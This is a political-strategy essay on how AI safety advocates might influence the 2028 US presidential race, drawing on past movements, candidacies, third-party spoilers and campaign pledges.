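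*Disarmed* (2006), by the political scientist Kristin Goss, asks why gun control, another cause with a large but inactive majority behind it, never produced a mass movement in America. Its leaders tended to pursue sweeping national laws through experts and sympathetic officials, and they neglected the smaller local campaigns that ordinary people could join and win. AI safety groups have some of the same habits. The campaigns against data centres do offer local victories, but blocking a data centre may only move it to the next county, whereas each town that closed its saloons achieved part of what the Anti-Saloon League wanted.

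Advocates also lack a single question to ask every candidate. The League asked whether a legislator would vote for its bill, and the freeze campaign could state its aim in one sentence. AI safety groups' demands range from incident reports to a complete halt, so a politician can satisfy some groups with a small concession and claim to support them all. The League also accepted partial measures, town by town, but it chose which measure to demand and punished anyone who weakened it. If AI safety groups could agree on one bill in each Congress, they could do the same.

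AI safety advocates have an advantage because neither party has yet settled on a position. Sanders and Steve Bannon can both demand limits on AI, much as the League could count on both the Ku Klux Klan and the radical Industrial Workers of the World. Advocates also have far more money than Forsberg did. But they can't copy the most durable victories, because nothing in the Constitution obliges the government to regulate AI. AI companies are more likely to gain from the courts, where they can argue that safety rules violate their freedom of speech.

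### Are mass movements too slow for AI?

Some AI safety advocates think a mass movement would take too long, so advocates should concentrate on the presidency. One of them, who wants a wealthy ally to run for president, points out that American women won the vote 72 years after the Seneca Falls Convention, and that the civil rights movement needed a decade after *Brown v. Board of Education*, on top of earlier groundwork. They also argue that because AI is abstract, the public will act only once machines have taken their jobs. By then, they say, it may be too late to control AI, and companies could calm people with a guaranteed income.

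The five movements' dates only partly support this argument. The League went from its 1913 decision to ratification in less than six years. The freeze went from a short proposal to victory in nine states in two and a half years, and Sunrise had a law five years after its founding. If the AI safety movement began with the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, it will be more than five and a half years old at the 2028 election and nearly ten when the next presidential term ends. Other movements have won federal action in that time.

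But they built on earlier work. The League had spent twenty years organising churches before it asked for an amendment, Forsberg took her idea to established peace groups, and Sunrise could draw on decades of environmental campaigning. The quickest gains were also the weakest. The House's freeze resolution was not binding, and Republicans cut back the climate law as soon as they could. For anyone who expects transformative AI by 2030, the safer assumption is that a new movement can't win a law as secure as the gun rights protected by *Heller* in that time.

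Maar quotes the historian and peace campaigner E. P. Thompson, who thought most social movements last about six years and have little effect on larger political structures if they make no impact in that time. If the count for AI safety starts with the 2023 letter, its six years would end in the spring of 2029, soon after the inauguration. The League and the NRA lasted much longer because they had paid staff, which AI safety also has plenty of, and members who kept coming back.

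Millions of people campaigned to prevent nuclear war even though it was abstract, so the claim that AI is too abstract is the least convincing part of the argument. No American city had ever experienced a nuclear attack, and the details of missile policy were as technical as anything in AI. About 100 million people still watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. A movement can also influence a president, so the presidency isn't really an alternative to one. By April 1982, two years after Forsberg published her freeze proposal, Reagan's aides were worried about the movement because they thought its supporters might vote.

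## What could an AI safety candidate for president achieve?

Some AI safety advocates want one of their own to run for president in 2028. They have proposed Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who co-founded Facebook and funds AI safety work, and Brad Carson, a former congressman who helped build the movement's political network. Either would probably lose, but supporters argue that a losing campaign can still change policy. Their best precedent is Jay Inslee's 2019 campaign. He rarely polled above 1%, yet a stronger rival adopted much of his climate plan. The worst precedent is from 1844, when an antislavery party may well have helped elect a president who opposed almost everything it wanted.

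### The case for Dustin Moskovitz

The advocate who proposed Moskovitz in an online essay thinks most people in AI safety would make poor candidates because they come from research and few voters have heard of them. Moskovitz has run large organisations and co-founded the software company Asana and Coefficient Giving, one of the biggest effective altruist funders. He could pay for his own campaign and start it quickly. The advocate gives him only a "non-zero chance" of winning the Democratic nomination, so most of the argument is about what he could gain from a losing campaign.

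An AI safety candidate would draw national attention to the issue and bring together staff, donors and volunteers who could support later candidates. In a crowded field, the candidate might also win enough support to bargain with the eventual nominee, perhaps for a job as the next administration's AI czar. If nobody took an interest, the candidate could drop out before spending much.

The essay admits that Moskovitz's wealth might put off Democratic primary voters. In the 2020 primaries, the billionaire Michael Bloomberg spent more than $1 billion and won only American Samoa, and Tom Steyer, also a billionaire, spent over $300 million without winning a delegate. The essay also assumes that a President Moskovitz could easily get sweeping AI regulation through a friendly Congress. According to CBS News, Democrats won 56 Senate seats in 2026, an exceptional result that still leaves them four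 votes short of ending a filibuster.

The writer's complaint that few ambitious Democrats have committed to AI safety is out of date. In September 2026, Colvin found potential contenders rushing to show that they took the warnings seriously, even though none of them was an AI safety candidate. Moskovitz would therefore bring less new attention to AI safety than he could have in 2024, but he might still get the others to be more specific.

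### The case for Brad Carson

A Carson candidacy is a more practical possibility. McHugh reported on 13 November 2026 that Carson was likely to run as a Democrat, citing two people who knew his plans. One of them stressed that Carson had not made a final decision, and he had announced nothing by early December. He was not among the eight leading contenders Stokel-Walker profiled on 1 December.

Carson's backers are betting that AI will become the most important issue in American politics. One person McHugh spoke to was 90% confident that AI would matter a great deal in the presidential election, and thought Carson was better placed than anyone in the current field to use the AI safety community's money. The community may soon have much more money if Anthropic goes public.

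Carson also has a more conventional background than most AI safety advocates. He represented eastern Oklahoma in Congress for two terms, lost a Senate race in 2004, and earned a Bronze Star for his work in Iraq, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). He later served as undersecretary of the Army and president of the University of Tulsa. He told Roll Call that present harms, such as chatbots that endanger children, weaken the institutions people will need to deal with loss of control over AI. This argument would let him talk to parents and teachers about their own worries while still addressing loss of control, his main worry.

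An AI safety candidate may well find an audience. The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* is by a congressional candidate who had planned not to mention AI for the first few months of a campaign in rural Virginia, but voters asked about it at every event in the first week. However, if voters already ask ordinary candidates about AI, they may not feel they need a specialist.

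Carson's weaknesses are serious. He has not served in Congress since 2005 or held any government post since 2016, and few voters know his name. One person familiar with his plans called the campaign a "keyhole shot". His network took $40 million from Anthropic, and Politico's polling suggests that Americans don't much distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies. The network also spent millions helping Republicans, which a rival would surely mention in a Democratic debate.

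The party's debate rules make Carson's position more awkward. Candidates must denounce advertising that outside groups buy for them and pledge not to ask super PACs or politically active nonprofits for such help, according to Truthout's *DNC Mandates 2028 Presidential Hopefuls Reject Dark Money for Debate Eligibility*. Carson created Public First Action, which is that kind of nonprofit. If it bought advertisements for him, he would have to denounce them, but only once, according to CBS News, and the group could keep spending.

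Federal law may be a bigger obstacle than the pledge. It bars an organisation a candidate has established or controls from spending unlimited contributions on federal elections, so Carson's lawyers would have to work out whether this applies to Public First's super PACs. Moskovitz would have neither problem if he spent only his own money, since candidates can legally give their own campaigns any amount and the pledge covers only outside groups.

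Carson's candidacy could also damage Public First, the network he co-founded. Staff at its Republican arm would find it harder to win the trust of Republican legislators while he was running as a Democrat. This might matter even if he lost quietly, whereas the drawbacks McHugh reports would not matter much in that case.

### Inslee and Yang in the 2020 primaries

Jay Inslee, the governor of Washington state, entered the Democratic race in March 2019 and made climate change his central issue. He published six detailed climate plans totaling about 200 pages. He met the donor requirement for the September debate but not the polling requirement, and withdrew in August.

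Two weeks later, Elizabeth Warren adopted Inslee's ten-year plan for clean electricity, vehicles and buildings, and named him as its source. Inslee had also pressed for a debate on climate alone. The party refused, but CNN questioned ten candidates about climate for seven hours in early September. Activists had demanded a climate debate too, so he deserves only part of the credit for the CNN event.

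Inslee's staff probably had more influence than he did. Several of them founded Evergreen Action in 2020 and rewrote his plans as proposals for Congress and the next president. One of them, Maggie Thomas, had worked for Warren after Inslee and later became chief of staff in Joe Biden's White House climate office. Biden's target of carbon-free electricity by 2035 was close to what Inslee had proposed, though the climate law Congress passed in 2022 included no such requirement. Inslee's campaign raised less than $10 million, which makes it an unusually cheap way to influence policy.

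Inslee did not gain the bargaining power that Moskovitz's supporter hopes for. Democratic candidates generally need 15% of the vote in a state or district to win delegates there, and Inslee dropped out before anyone voted. Pete Buttigieg had some bargaining power in 2020 because he had won delegates, and he endorsed Biden just before the biggest day of primaries. Biden later made him transportation secretary. A candidate with 1% support would probably have to rely on good ideas and capable staff.

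Andrew Yang got much more attention than Inslee. He was an entrepreneur with no political experience who warned that automation would destroy millions of jobs and proposed giving every American adult $1,000 a month. He raised about $40 million and appeared in most of the debates. He had about 5% support in the first round of the Iowa caucuses. He then got 2.8% of the vote in New Hampshire and withdrew that night.

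None of the leading candidates adopted his basic income proposal, but voters may have become slightly more supportive of it. In polls by The Hill and HarrisX, support among registered voters rose from 43% in February 2019 to 49% that September, although chance could explain much of a change that small.

The $1,200 payments that Congress approved for most adults in March 2020, six weeks after Yang withdrew, are weak evidence of his influence, though his supporters sometimes cite them. Congress had sent out similar payments during the slowdowns of 2001 and 2008, and in 2020 it was responding to the pandemic. It passed nothing to deal with automation. Yang's fame also didn't give him a lasting base. He ran for mayor of New York in 2021, led the early polls and finished fourth in the Democratic primary.

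Inslee probably achieved more than Yang with less attention because his party already wanted what he was offering. In an April 2019 CNN poll, about eight in ten Democratic voters said it was very important that a candidate support aggressive action on climate change, so Warren could take his plan without defending an unfamiliar idea. AI safety in 2028 is somewhere between Inslee's cause and Yang's. Most Democratic voters think AI is moving too fast, and the contenders have said they want rules, but few have written detailed ones. A safety candidate could help by supplying them. If that candidate mainly demanded a complete halt to AI development, the others might listen politely, as they did to Yang, without changing their positions.

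Will Hurd, a former Texas congressman who had sat on OpenAI's board, made AI one of his themes in the 2024 Republican presidential race. He never qualified for a debate and withdrew in October 2023. Most voters never heard his views on AI, so Carson would need to get into the debates to attract attention. The Democrats have not yet published the polling and fundraising thresholds for qualifying.

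### How a third-party run can backfire

Losing a primary is fairly safe for a cause, because the candidate's supporters can still vote for the party's nominee in November. But a third-party candidate runs in the general election and may take votes from whichever nominee is closer on the issue. If those votes would have decided the result, the less favourable nominee wins, which political scientists call the spoiler effect.

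The Liberty Party wanted the federal government to act against slavery wherever it had the power. Its candidate in the 1844 election was James Birney, a former slaveholder turned abolitionist. Both major-party candidates owned slaves, but they differed over Texas, whose annexation would add a large slave state to the country. The Democrat, James Polk, campaigned for annexation. The Whig, Henry Clay, opposed immediate annexation, though he wavered as the election approached.

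Birney got about 62,000 votes, or 2.3%. In New York he got 15,812, roughly three times Polk's margin over Clay there. Polk won the electoral vote 170 to 105, including New York's 36 votes. If Clay had won New York, he would have become president by 141 to 134.

Whether Clay would have won New York without Birney in the race depends on what Birney's supporters would have done. The table shows the actual result, followed by several possibilities.

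| What Birney's New York voters do | Clay | Polk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Birney, as they did | 232,482 | 237,588 | Polk by 5,106 |
| One quarter vote for Clay, the rest stay home | 236,435 | 237,588 | Polk by 1,153 |
| Half vote for Clay, the rest stay home | 240,388 | 237,588 | Clay by 2,800 |
| 60% vote for Clay, 40% for Polk | 241,969 | 243,913 | Polk by 1,944 |
| 70% vote for Clay, 30% for Polk | 243,550 | 242,332 | Clay by 1,218 |

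Clay needed a net gain of 5,107 votes, which he would have got if 32% of Birney's voters had supported him and the rest had stayed home. This seems likely because many of Birney's voters came from Whig areas, but some abolitionists would never have voted for a slaveholder. Historians still disagree about whether Clay would have gained enough votes.

Congress approved the annexation of Texas a few days before Polk took office, and Texas joined the Union as a slave state that December. Polk then went to war with Mexico and took a huge territory, and Americans spent the next decade arguing over whether to allow slavery there. Neither major party had adopted the Liberty Party's aims.

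The Liberty Party may have helped the antislavery cause in the longer run. Most of its members joined the Free Soil Party, which made the milder demand that slavery stay out of the new territories. The Free Soil Party won 10% of the vote in 1848, and many of its leaders later helped found the Republican Party. Corey Brooks's *Liberty Power* (2016) argues that antislavery third parties used the balance of power in state legislatures to elect sympathetic senators. But the country did not abolish slavery until 1865, after a civil war and 21 years after Birney's defeat, and few people who worry about AI expect to have that long.

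Ralph Nader's campaign in 2000 is a much clearer case. Running for the Green Party, he attacked both major parties as servants of big business and won nearly 2.9 million votes, or 2.7%. He got 97,488 votes in Florida, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537, which decided the presidency. Michael Herron and Jeffrey Lewis's *Did Ralph Nader Spoil a Gore Presidency?* (2007) used individual Florida ballots to estimate that only about 60% of Nader's voters there preferred Gore to Bush. Even so, if all of Nader's Florida voters had chosen between Bush and Gore, Gore would have gained a net total of roughly 19,500 votes.

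Nader hoped to reach 5% of the national vote, which would have earned the Greens public money for the next election. He fell short, and no significant part of his platform became law. In March 2001 Bush rejected the Kyoto climate treaty and dropped a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. Democrats did not try to win back Nader's supporters by adopting his ideas. When he ran again in 2004, they went to court to keep him off the ballot in several states, and he got 0.4%.

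The same arithmetic would apply in 2028. Suppose one nominee would otherwise win a state by one percentage point, and an AI safety candidate takes 3%. That reverses the result if more than two-thirds of those voters would have backed the leader and the rest the other nominee. The candidate would probably draw more from Democrats, who are more worried about the pace of AI. If the Democratic nominee wanted inspections of AI companies and the Republican was JD Vance, who sees no evidence that AI will destroy human life, votes for the AI safety candidate could defeat the nominee the movement preferred.

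A threat to run is sometimes more useful than running, because a party still has time to respond. *Tucker Carlson planning third-party presidential run if Rubio wins GOP nomination* (Rosenberg, 2026) relays a Washington Examiner report that Carlson, the conservative broadcaster, is considering a third-party campaign if the Republicans nominate Marco Rubio, but would stay out if they chose Vance. Carlson has a large audience, and Republicans know exactly what he wants. Carson and Moskovitz have no such following, so neither party would worry much about a similar threat from them. If they made one anyway and a nominee ignored it, they would have to back down or run and perhaps help elect the worse candidate.

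### Perot and the deficit

Ross Perot, a Texas billionaire who ran in 1992, was probably the most successful third-party candidate of the last century. The federal government was borrowing about $290 billion that year, and Perot bought half-hour television slots to explain the deficit with charts. He led both George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton in some polls in June, quit the race in July and returned in October. He won 18.9% of the vote but no electoral votes. In exit polls, his supporters were evenly divided between Bush and Clinton as a second choice, so he probably did not change who won.

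Clinton had campaigned on a middle-class tax cut but dropped it as president. In 1993 his plan to reduce the deficit through tax rises and spending cuts passed the House by two votes and the Senate on a tie-breaking vote. The political scientists Ronald Rapoport and Walter Stone show in *Three's a Crowd* (2005) how Republicans then courted Perot's supporters. Their 1994 manifesto, the Contract with America, prominently featured a balanced budget amendment and term limits, both popular with Perot's voters. By 1998 the government was running a surplus.

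Perot had a lot of help, however. Clinton's economic advisers and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan, wanted lower deficits for their own reasons, and Congress had been trying to reduce them since the mid-1980s. A booming economy then produced much of the surplus. Perot's other main cause was opposing the North American Free Trade Agreement, but leaders of both parties supported it, and Congress approved it a year after the election. The support of nearly 20 million voters seems to have helped Perot speed up a policy that powerful people already favoured, but not to have let him stop one they wanted.

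### Carrick Flynn's primary and the cost of a bad defeat

Effective altruist donors have tried to elect a fellow effective altruist before. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI policy, ran for Congress in a new Oregon district, campaigning mainly on preventing pandemics. A super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million to support him, an unusually large amount for a House primary.

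Flynn came second with about 18% of the vote, half the share of the winner, state legislator Andrea Salinas. The super PAC had spent roughly $800 for each vote he got. The money became the main story of the race. His opponents jointly denounced it, and many voters first heard of Flynn through heavy advertising funded by a billionaire they knew nothing about. The campaign does not appear to have led to any pandemic policy. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud, which embarrassed those who had taken his money.

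Carson has a better record than Flynn, who had never held office, and AI now interests voters far more than pandemics did in 2022. But Carson's backers also plan to overcome his obscurity with a lot of money from a few rich people, and primary voters could react the same way.

A bad result might also change what other politicians believe. Bores's defeat in New York did little damage, partly because he came second and his opponent promised much the same policies. But if a presidential candidate campaigned only on AI safety and got 1% in South Carolina, candidates for Congress might conclude that voters who tell pollsters they fear AI don't vote on it.

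How much a poor result should change politicians' minds depends on how well the candidate was expected to do. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that her state has a substantial bloc of AI safety voters. An obscure candidate with little money would do badly 90% of the time without such a bloc and 70% of the time with one, so that candidate's failure should lower her estimate only to 25%. A candidate who has $100 million and appears in every debate might do badly 80% of the time without the bloc but only 30% of the time with it, so failure should lower her estimate to 14%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a defeat can do more harm when the campaign was well funded.

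Real senators may not be so careful, and the AI industry would encourage them to read a great deal into any defeat. According to The New Republic, the industry has said openly that it wanted to make an example of Bores. Its super PAC could spend a few million dollars against a safety candidate who was going to lose anyway and then claim credit for the loss, much as the crypto industry did with Sherrod Brown. Nobody could take Inslee's 1% as proof that Democrats didn't care about the climate, because so many polls showed that they did, but AI safety has no such polling record.

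A candidate could limit the damage by announcing modest aims at the start, such as getting a question about loss of control into the first debate and persuading rivals to endorse a particular bill. Dropping out before the first primary, as Inslee did, would also avoid an embarrassing vote count. But a candidate who is obviously going to drop out has trouble attracting good staff and reporters, and Carson's donors would have to accept that such a campaign could not use most of their money well. They might achieve more by backing a sitting governor or senator willing to make AI safety a central issue. Inslee was already an established figure after six years as a governor, which made it easier for Warren to borrow his plan and his staff.

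## When in the race can advocates win commitments, and do presidents keep them?

Seth Herd thinks AI safety advocates should concentrate on the primaries. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, he predicts that every candidate will sound cautious about AI by the general election because voters are worried about it. Advocates would then learn little from what the nominees said, so he wants them to act before the end of 2027, either by finding a candidate who is sincerely cautious or by persuading one to be.

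California's 2026 race for governor fits his prediction fairly well. That September, CalMatters asked both nominees what they would do about AI risks (*Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines*, 2026). Republican Steve Hilton called the risks a "very urgent priority" and said he was "very interested" in outside monitoring of AI developers, but declined to endorse it. Democrat Xavier Becerra's campaign promised "firm guardrails" but did not answer when asked whether he would carry out the recommendations Gavin Newsom had just ordered. Becerra was 22 points ahead and had little reason to make commitments.

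Candidates in close races may say nothing about AI regulation. Politico reported that Democratic consultants were privately telling candidates in battleground contests to avoid the subject for fear of super PAC attacks, according to Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'*.

Herd also overlooks the difference between the parties. If JD Vance faced one of the Democrats who want inspections or licences, that election would probably matter more for AI policy than the choice among those Democrats. But advocates would have much less influence over it, because campaigns change few votes once each candidate has a party label. Herd is therefore right that advocates have the most influence in the primaries.

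### Does the party decide?

Advocates who wait until the first primary votes in January 2028 may be too late to win commitments. In *The Party Decides* (2008), the political scientists Marty Cohen, David Karol, Hans Noel and John Zaller argued that party networks usually settle a nomination before anyone votes. They argued that party leaders had regained control of nominations within about a decade of the early 1970s reforms that let voters choose most convention delegates.

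These networks, which include activists, donors and officials, spend the year before the primaries looking for a contender who could win and whom they could all accept. They endorse their choice, who then tends to attract money, staff and news coverage. In contests from 1980 to 2004, early endorsements predicted the outcome better than early polls or fundraising did.

Donald Trump then won the 2016 Republican nomination, although no sitting governor or member of Congress had endorsed him before the Iowa caucuses. Jeb Bush, an early favourite of party insiders, won only four delegates despite having more than $100 million in super PAC support.

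The four political scientists conceded in *Party Versus Faction in the Reformed Presidential Nominating System* (2016) that insiders had become weaker, because candidates could now reach voters through new media, raise money without the party's help and appeal to one faction. But they pointed out that most leading Republicans had endorsed nobody, so voters had no party decision to follow. Democrats did coordinate in 2020, though very late. Joe Biden won South Carolina after Representative James Clyburn endorsed him, and two of his rivals endorsed him within three days of that win.

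The Free Press (2026), reporting on a Democratic conference in Denver after the midterms, says the invisible primary is over and calls the present contest "total chaos". One of Herd's commenters instead expects the Democratic establishment to rally around a single candidate. Herd replies that advocates could still persuade the establishment, though it would be harder to tell who was sincere. Either way, contenders need money, staff and endorsements in 2027 and can't yet be sure which groups will matter, so a small group can ask for the most that year.

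### Before the voting

The Service Employees International Union used the invisible primary well in 2007 by telling the Democratic contenders that anyone who wanted its endorsement needed a detailed plan for universal health coverage. At a forum the union co-hosted that March, Barack Obama had to admit that his plan wasn't ready. He published one in May, and in 2010 he signed a health law with much the same outline. However, the law required adults to buy insurance, a requirement he had opposed as a candidate.

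The union could offer volunteers as well as money. AI safety groups have few volunteers, but they know people who understand AI. A contender hiring a policy team in spring 2027 will have trouble finding such people. An adviser who joins then can help write the first speech on AI, which the candidate will have to defend for the next eighteen months.

Advocates can also ask for a written pledge. The best-known example is the Taxpayer Protection Pledge, which the activist Grover Norquist introduced in 1986. Signers promise voters to oppose any increase in income tax rates, and to oppose any cut in deductions unless lower rates offset it. During a debate before the 1988 New Hampshire primary, a rival handed Senator Bob Dole a copy, and he declined to sign. He lost the state to George H. W. Bush, who had promised no new taxes. Bush accepted a tax increase in 1990 and lost the presidency two years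 later, though a recession had also hurt him. By 2012, 238 of the 242 Republicans in the House had signed the pledge.

Most of them would have opposed tax rises anyway, so the pledge probably changed fewer minds than that number suggests. It worked mainly by making a later reversal politically riskier. The pledge was easy for voters to understand, a vote in Congress could reveal a breach, and the next primary challenger could use that breach in an advertisement.

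Questionnaires ask for more detail, which can hurt a sympathetic candidate. In 2019 Kamala Harris told the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in a questionnaire that she supported access to gender-transition surgery for prisoners and detained immigrants. Five years later, Trump's campaign built some of its most heavily aired ads around that position. An AI safety group that asks every contender to endorse a complete halt could give a candidate's opponent similar material. It might get more useful answers by asking about measures a nominee could comfortably defend in a swing state such as Pennsylvania.

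### From the early states to the inauguration

Candidates meet many voters in the early states, and a well-prepared voter can get an answer that a lobbyist can't. In May 2019 an ACLU volunteer in South Carolina asked Biden on camera whether he would end the Hyde Amendment's ban on most federal funding for abortion, and he said yes. A month later his campaign said that he had misheard the question and still supported the ban. Other Democrats attacked him, and within about a day he came out against it. AI safety advocates could train a few dozen people in South Carolina and Nevada to ask one question at every public event and record the answers.

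Debates let candidates make promises in front of millions of people. Clyburn urged Biden to use the South Carolina debate on 25 February 2020 to promise to put a Black woman on the Supreme Court. Biden made the promise, and Clyburn endorsed him the next day. Biden nominated Ketanji Brown Jackson exactly two years after the debate. Clyburn had asked for something a president could do with a single nomination, and he had asked when Biden badly needed his help.

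The party platform is written later, usually after the nominee has won the primaries, and it binds nobody. Bernie Sanders's supporters got a $15 minimum wage into the Democratic platform in 2016. When Democrats next controlled the White House and Congress, in 2021, a proposal to add it to a budget bill failed in the Senate with 42 votes. Biden raised the minimum for federal contractors by executive order, and Trump revoked the order in 2025. A sentence about AI in the platform is still useful because staff and legislators can cite it later, but advocates shouldn't put much money or effort into getting it.

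Appointments are worth more effort. Before the 2024 election, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, led Project 2025, which produced a policy book of about 900 pages and a database of possible appointees. Trump said during the campaign that he knew nothing about the project. After winning, he chose Russell Vought, who wrote the book's chapter on the president's executive office, to run the White House budget office, and Brendan Carr, who wrote the chapter on the Federal Communications Commission, to chair that commission. Both had served in Trump's first term, so he hardly needed the project to find them, but they arrived with written plans for the agencies they would lead.

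AI safety advocates could prepare in the same way for the posts whose holders decide which models to test or restrict. Nominees start planning their transitions around the time of the conventions, so the names and draft orders need to be ready by August 2028. Preparing in secret would be a mistake. In 2023 Politico drew national attention to AI policy fellows working in Congress with funding from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and critics still cite this as evidence that a few rich donors are steering policy.

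### The rival agendas for 2028

Most of the groups drafting AI policy for the next campaign are Democratic, and they disagree about how hostile the party should be to the industry. In January 2026, advocacy groups objected that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI had deep ties to large technology companies (Axios, *Inside Democrats' AI division*, 2026). Congressional Progressive Caucus chair Greg Casar later urged all Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires (Common Dreams, *'Stand With the People'*). In October 2026, Guardrails Action threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to candidates who would not commit to safety regulation (Gold, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, 2026).

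Unions also want strict rules, mainly to protect jobs. Leaders of the 65 unions in the AFL-CIO, the main American labour federation, demanded significant regulation at its June convention, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). But they see data centre construction as a source of work for their members, so a candidate could please many of them with job protections and union construction contracts.

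The party's centre is organising too. Veterans of the Obama and Biden administrations are planning listening sessions around the country for a new group, the American Innovation Policy Forum, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). Third Way, a centrist think tank, has more than 100 people working on a menu of policies for the 2028 contenders, as Axios' *The Democratic establishment's ideas deficit* (2026) reported. If safety advocates don't offer these groups AI proposals, contenders who want a moderate programme will take whatever the groups write themselves.

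Alex Bores is trying to get Democrats to agree on an AI policy. "Even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs," he told Gioino (2026) in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5 million on the midterms, is putting an initial $1.1 million into research on how to talk with voters about AI (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). The group wants to be ready if worse incidents happen in the next year. Its research may help candidates win, but all of them could also use it to learn to sound concerned, which is the general-election problem Herd predicts.

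ControlAI approaches legislators one at a time. In Britain, its staff briefed members of Parliament and then asked them to sign a public statement about the danger from AI. More than 100 had signed by the end of 2025. The group also wants Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, but Fakti.bg names divided government as an obstacle. Several possible presidential candidates serve in Congress, so a statement they sign in 2027 could become a campaign position in 2028.

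On the right, a coalition led by the group Humans First sent Trump a letter asking for an executive order that would require companies to safety-test frontier models before releasing them. Steve Bannon and dozens of pastors and regional activists signed it, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Trump has kept testing voluntary. But Republican contenders court pastors and local activists in Iowa, so the coalition may do better with his would-be successors.

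The industry has its own agenda. In *2028*, Lehane (2026) lists five questions he thinks candidates must answer, beginning with how they will keep AI safe and people in control. A candidate could answer that one with a few sentences about human judgement, without making any commitment. Lehane recommends a path between letting AI advance "without speed limits" and leaving control to a "self-appointed elite", and compares the moment with the New Deal. In polling he cites, 66% of voters support continued AI development, but that includes the 53% of voters who want stronger safeguards. Another 24% want a pause, so about three-quarters want more restraint than there is now.

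These groups will not agree on a single programme, but some of their demands already overlap. In September 2026, organisations as different as Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies jointly asked the Senate for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws. Advocates could ask candidates in either party whether they support each of these.

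### Do winners keep their promises?

Presidents keep more of their commitments than most voters think. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Robert Thomson, Terry Royed, Elin Naurin and colleagues followed more than 20,000 promises from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries, including the United States. They picked out commitments in party manifestos to actions or results that could be verified, then judged whether the government had fulfilled each one fully, partly or not at all by the end of its term.

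Parties that governed alone kept the largest share of their promises. British governments at least partly fulfilled more than 80% of theirs. Parties in coalitions usually kept a smaller share, because they had to bargain with partners who had made different promises. American presidents' parties fell in between, at roughly 60%.

Whether an American president can keep a campaign promise depends partly on Congress. A British prime minister with a majority can normally pass a bill, but an American president may face divided government, in which the other party controls one or both chambers of Congress. Even when the president's party controls the Senate, a bill usually needs 60 votes to get through it. Biden kept his promise on the Hyde Amendment by leaving it out of his first budget, but Congress put it back. Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay prison two days after his inauguration,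 but Congress blocked the transfer of prisoners to the United States, and the prison was still open when he left office.

The 60% figure does not apply directly to AI. The researchers left out promises too vague to check and counted small commitments along with large ones. They also found that governments were more likely to keep promises to leave something as it was. A promise to veto any bill that would override state AI laws is of this kind, while a promise to create a licensing agency requires a new statute and annual funding.

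Advocates also have to get the promise from the person who wins. One of Herd's commenters gave the betting odds of becoming president as 22% for Vance, 13% each for Marco Rubio and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 11% for Jon Ossoff and 9% for Newsom. On those odds, if all three Democrats signed a pledge, there would be a 33% chance that the next president had signed it. If Vance and Rubio signed too, the chance would be 68%. If presidents kept 60% of such promises, the chances that the next president would both sign and keep the pledge would be about 20% and 41%. Betting odds two years before an election are unreliable, but the case for approaching Republicans would hold even if these were far off.

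### Telling a sincere promise from a convenient one

A position is more likely to be sincere if the candidate held it before it was popular, has repeated it to people who dislike it, or has lost something by acting on it. Hiring an expert on model testing is also evidence, because a candidate who only wants a line for a speech doesn't need one. These signs aren't proof, and a candidate who changed position recently may still be sincere, since many people became worried about AI in 2026 for good reasons.

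A candidate's sincerity matters less when the promise is precise, as Trump's list of possible justices was, than when it has to guide decisions nobody can foresee. A pledge written in 2027 can't specify what a president should do about a model that escapes its developer's control in 2030. Advocates need a president who cares about the problem, or has advisers who do, for decisions like that.

In November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado sought a commitment from his own party's leaders by withholding his endorsement in the contest for Senate majority leader. He asked for a "day one plan" on AI regulation, WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported. He also proposed a special committee, which Chris Van Hollen, one of the two candidates, said he supported. A spokeswoman for the other, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be "a top priority".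 It will be easier to check whether the committee exists than whether AI is a top priority, because a leader can call almost anything a priority.

Vague questions are easier to evade. The Democrats who dodged Sanders's call for a pause had political reasons to hedge, but Axios had also asked them about "machines that humans cannot control", and people can disagree about which machines those are.

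Here is a vague AI pledge that any contender could sign:

> As president, I will make sure that AI is safe and that human beings always remain in control.

And here is one that a reporter could check:

> By 20 April 2029, I will sign an order telling federal agencies to seek new AI contracts only with developers that let government experts test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations before its release. The tests will include checks for loss of control. By the same date, I will send Congress a bill requiring these tests for all developers of such models. I will veto any bill that overrides state AI safety laws without requiring these tests.

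The second pledge has a deadline, says which models it covers, and asks only for things a president can do personally. If Congress rejects the bill, the president has still kept the promise, and voters know to blame Congress. But the pledge leaves many gaps. A dangerous model might use less computing power than the threshold, a company might give up its federal contracts, and the order could include a Pentagon exemption that covers most government purchases. The pledge also wouldn't stop a company from releasing a model that failed the tests.

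Advocates who wanted that power would have to ask for it explicitly, and would get fewer signatures. They could start with the weaker pledge in spring 2027, when contenders are looking for support, and press for the stronger one if another serious incident makes candidates more willing to sign it. They would also need to pay someone to check whether the president has kept the pledge in April 2029, when many of the people who collected the signatures will have taken other jobs, some in the new administration.

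## Is 2028 a decisive election for AI governance?

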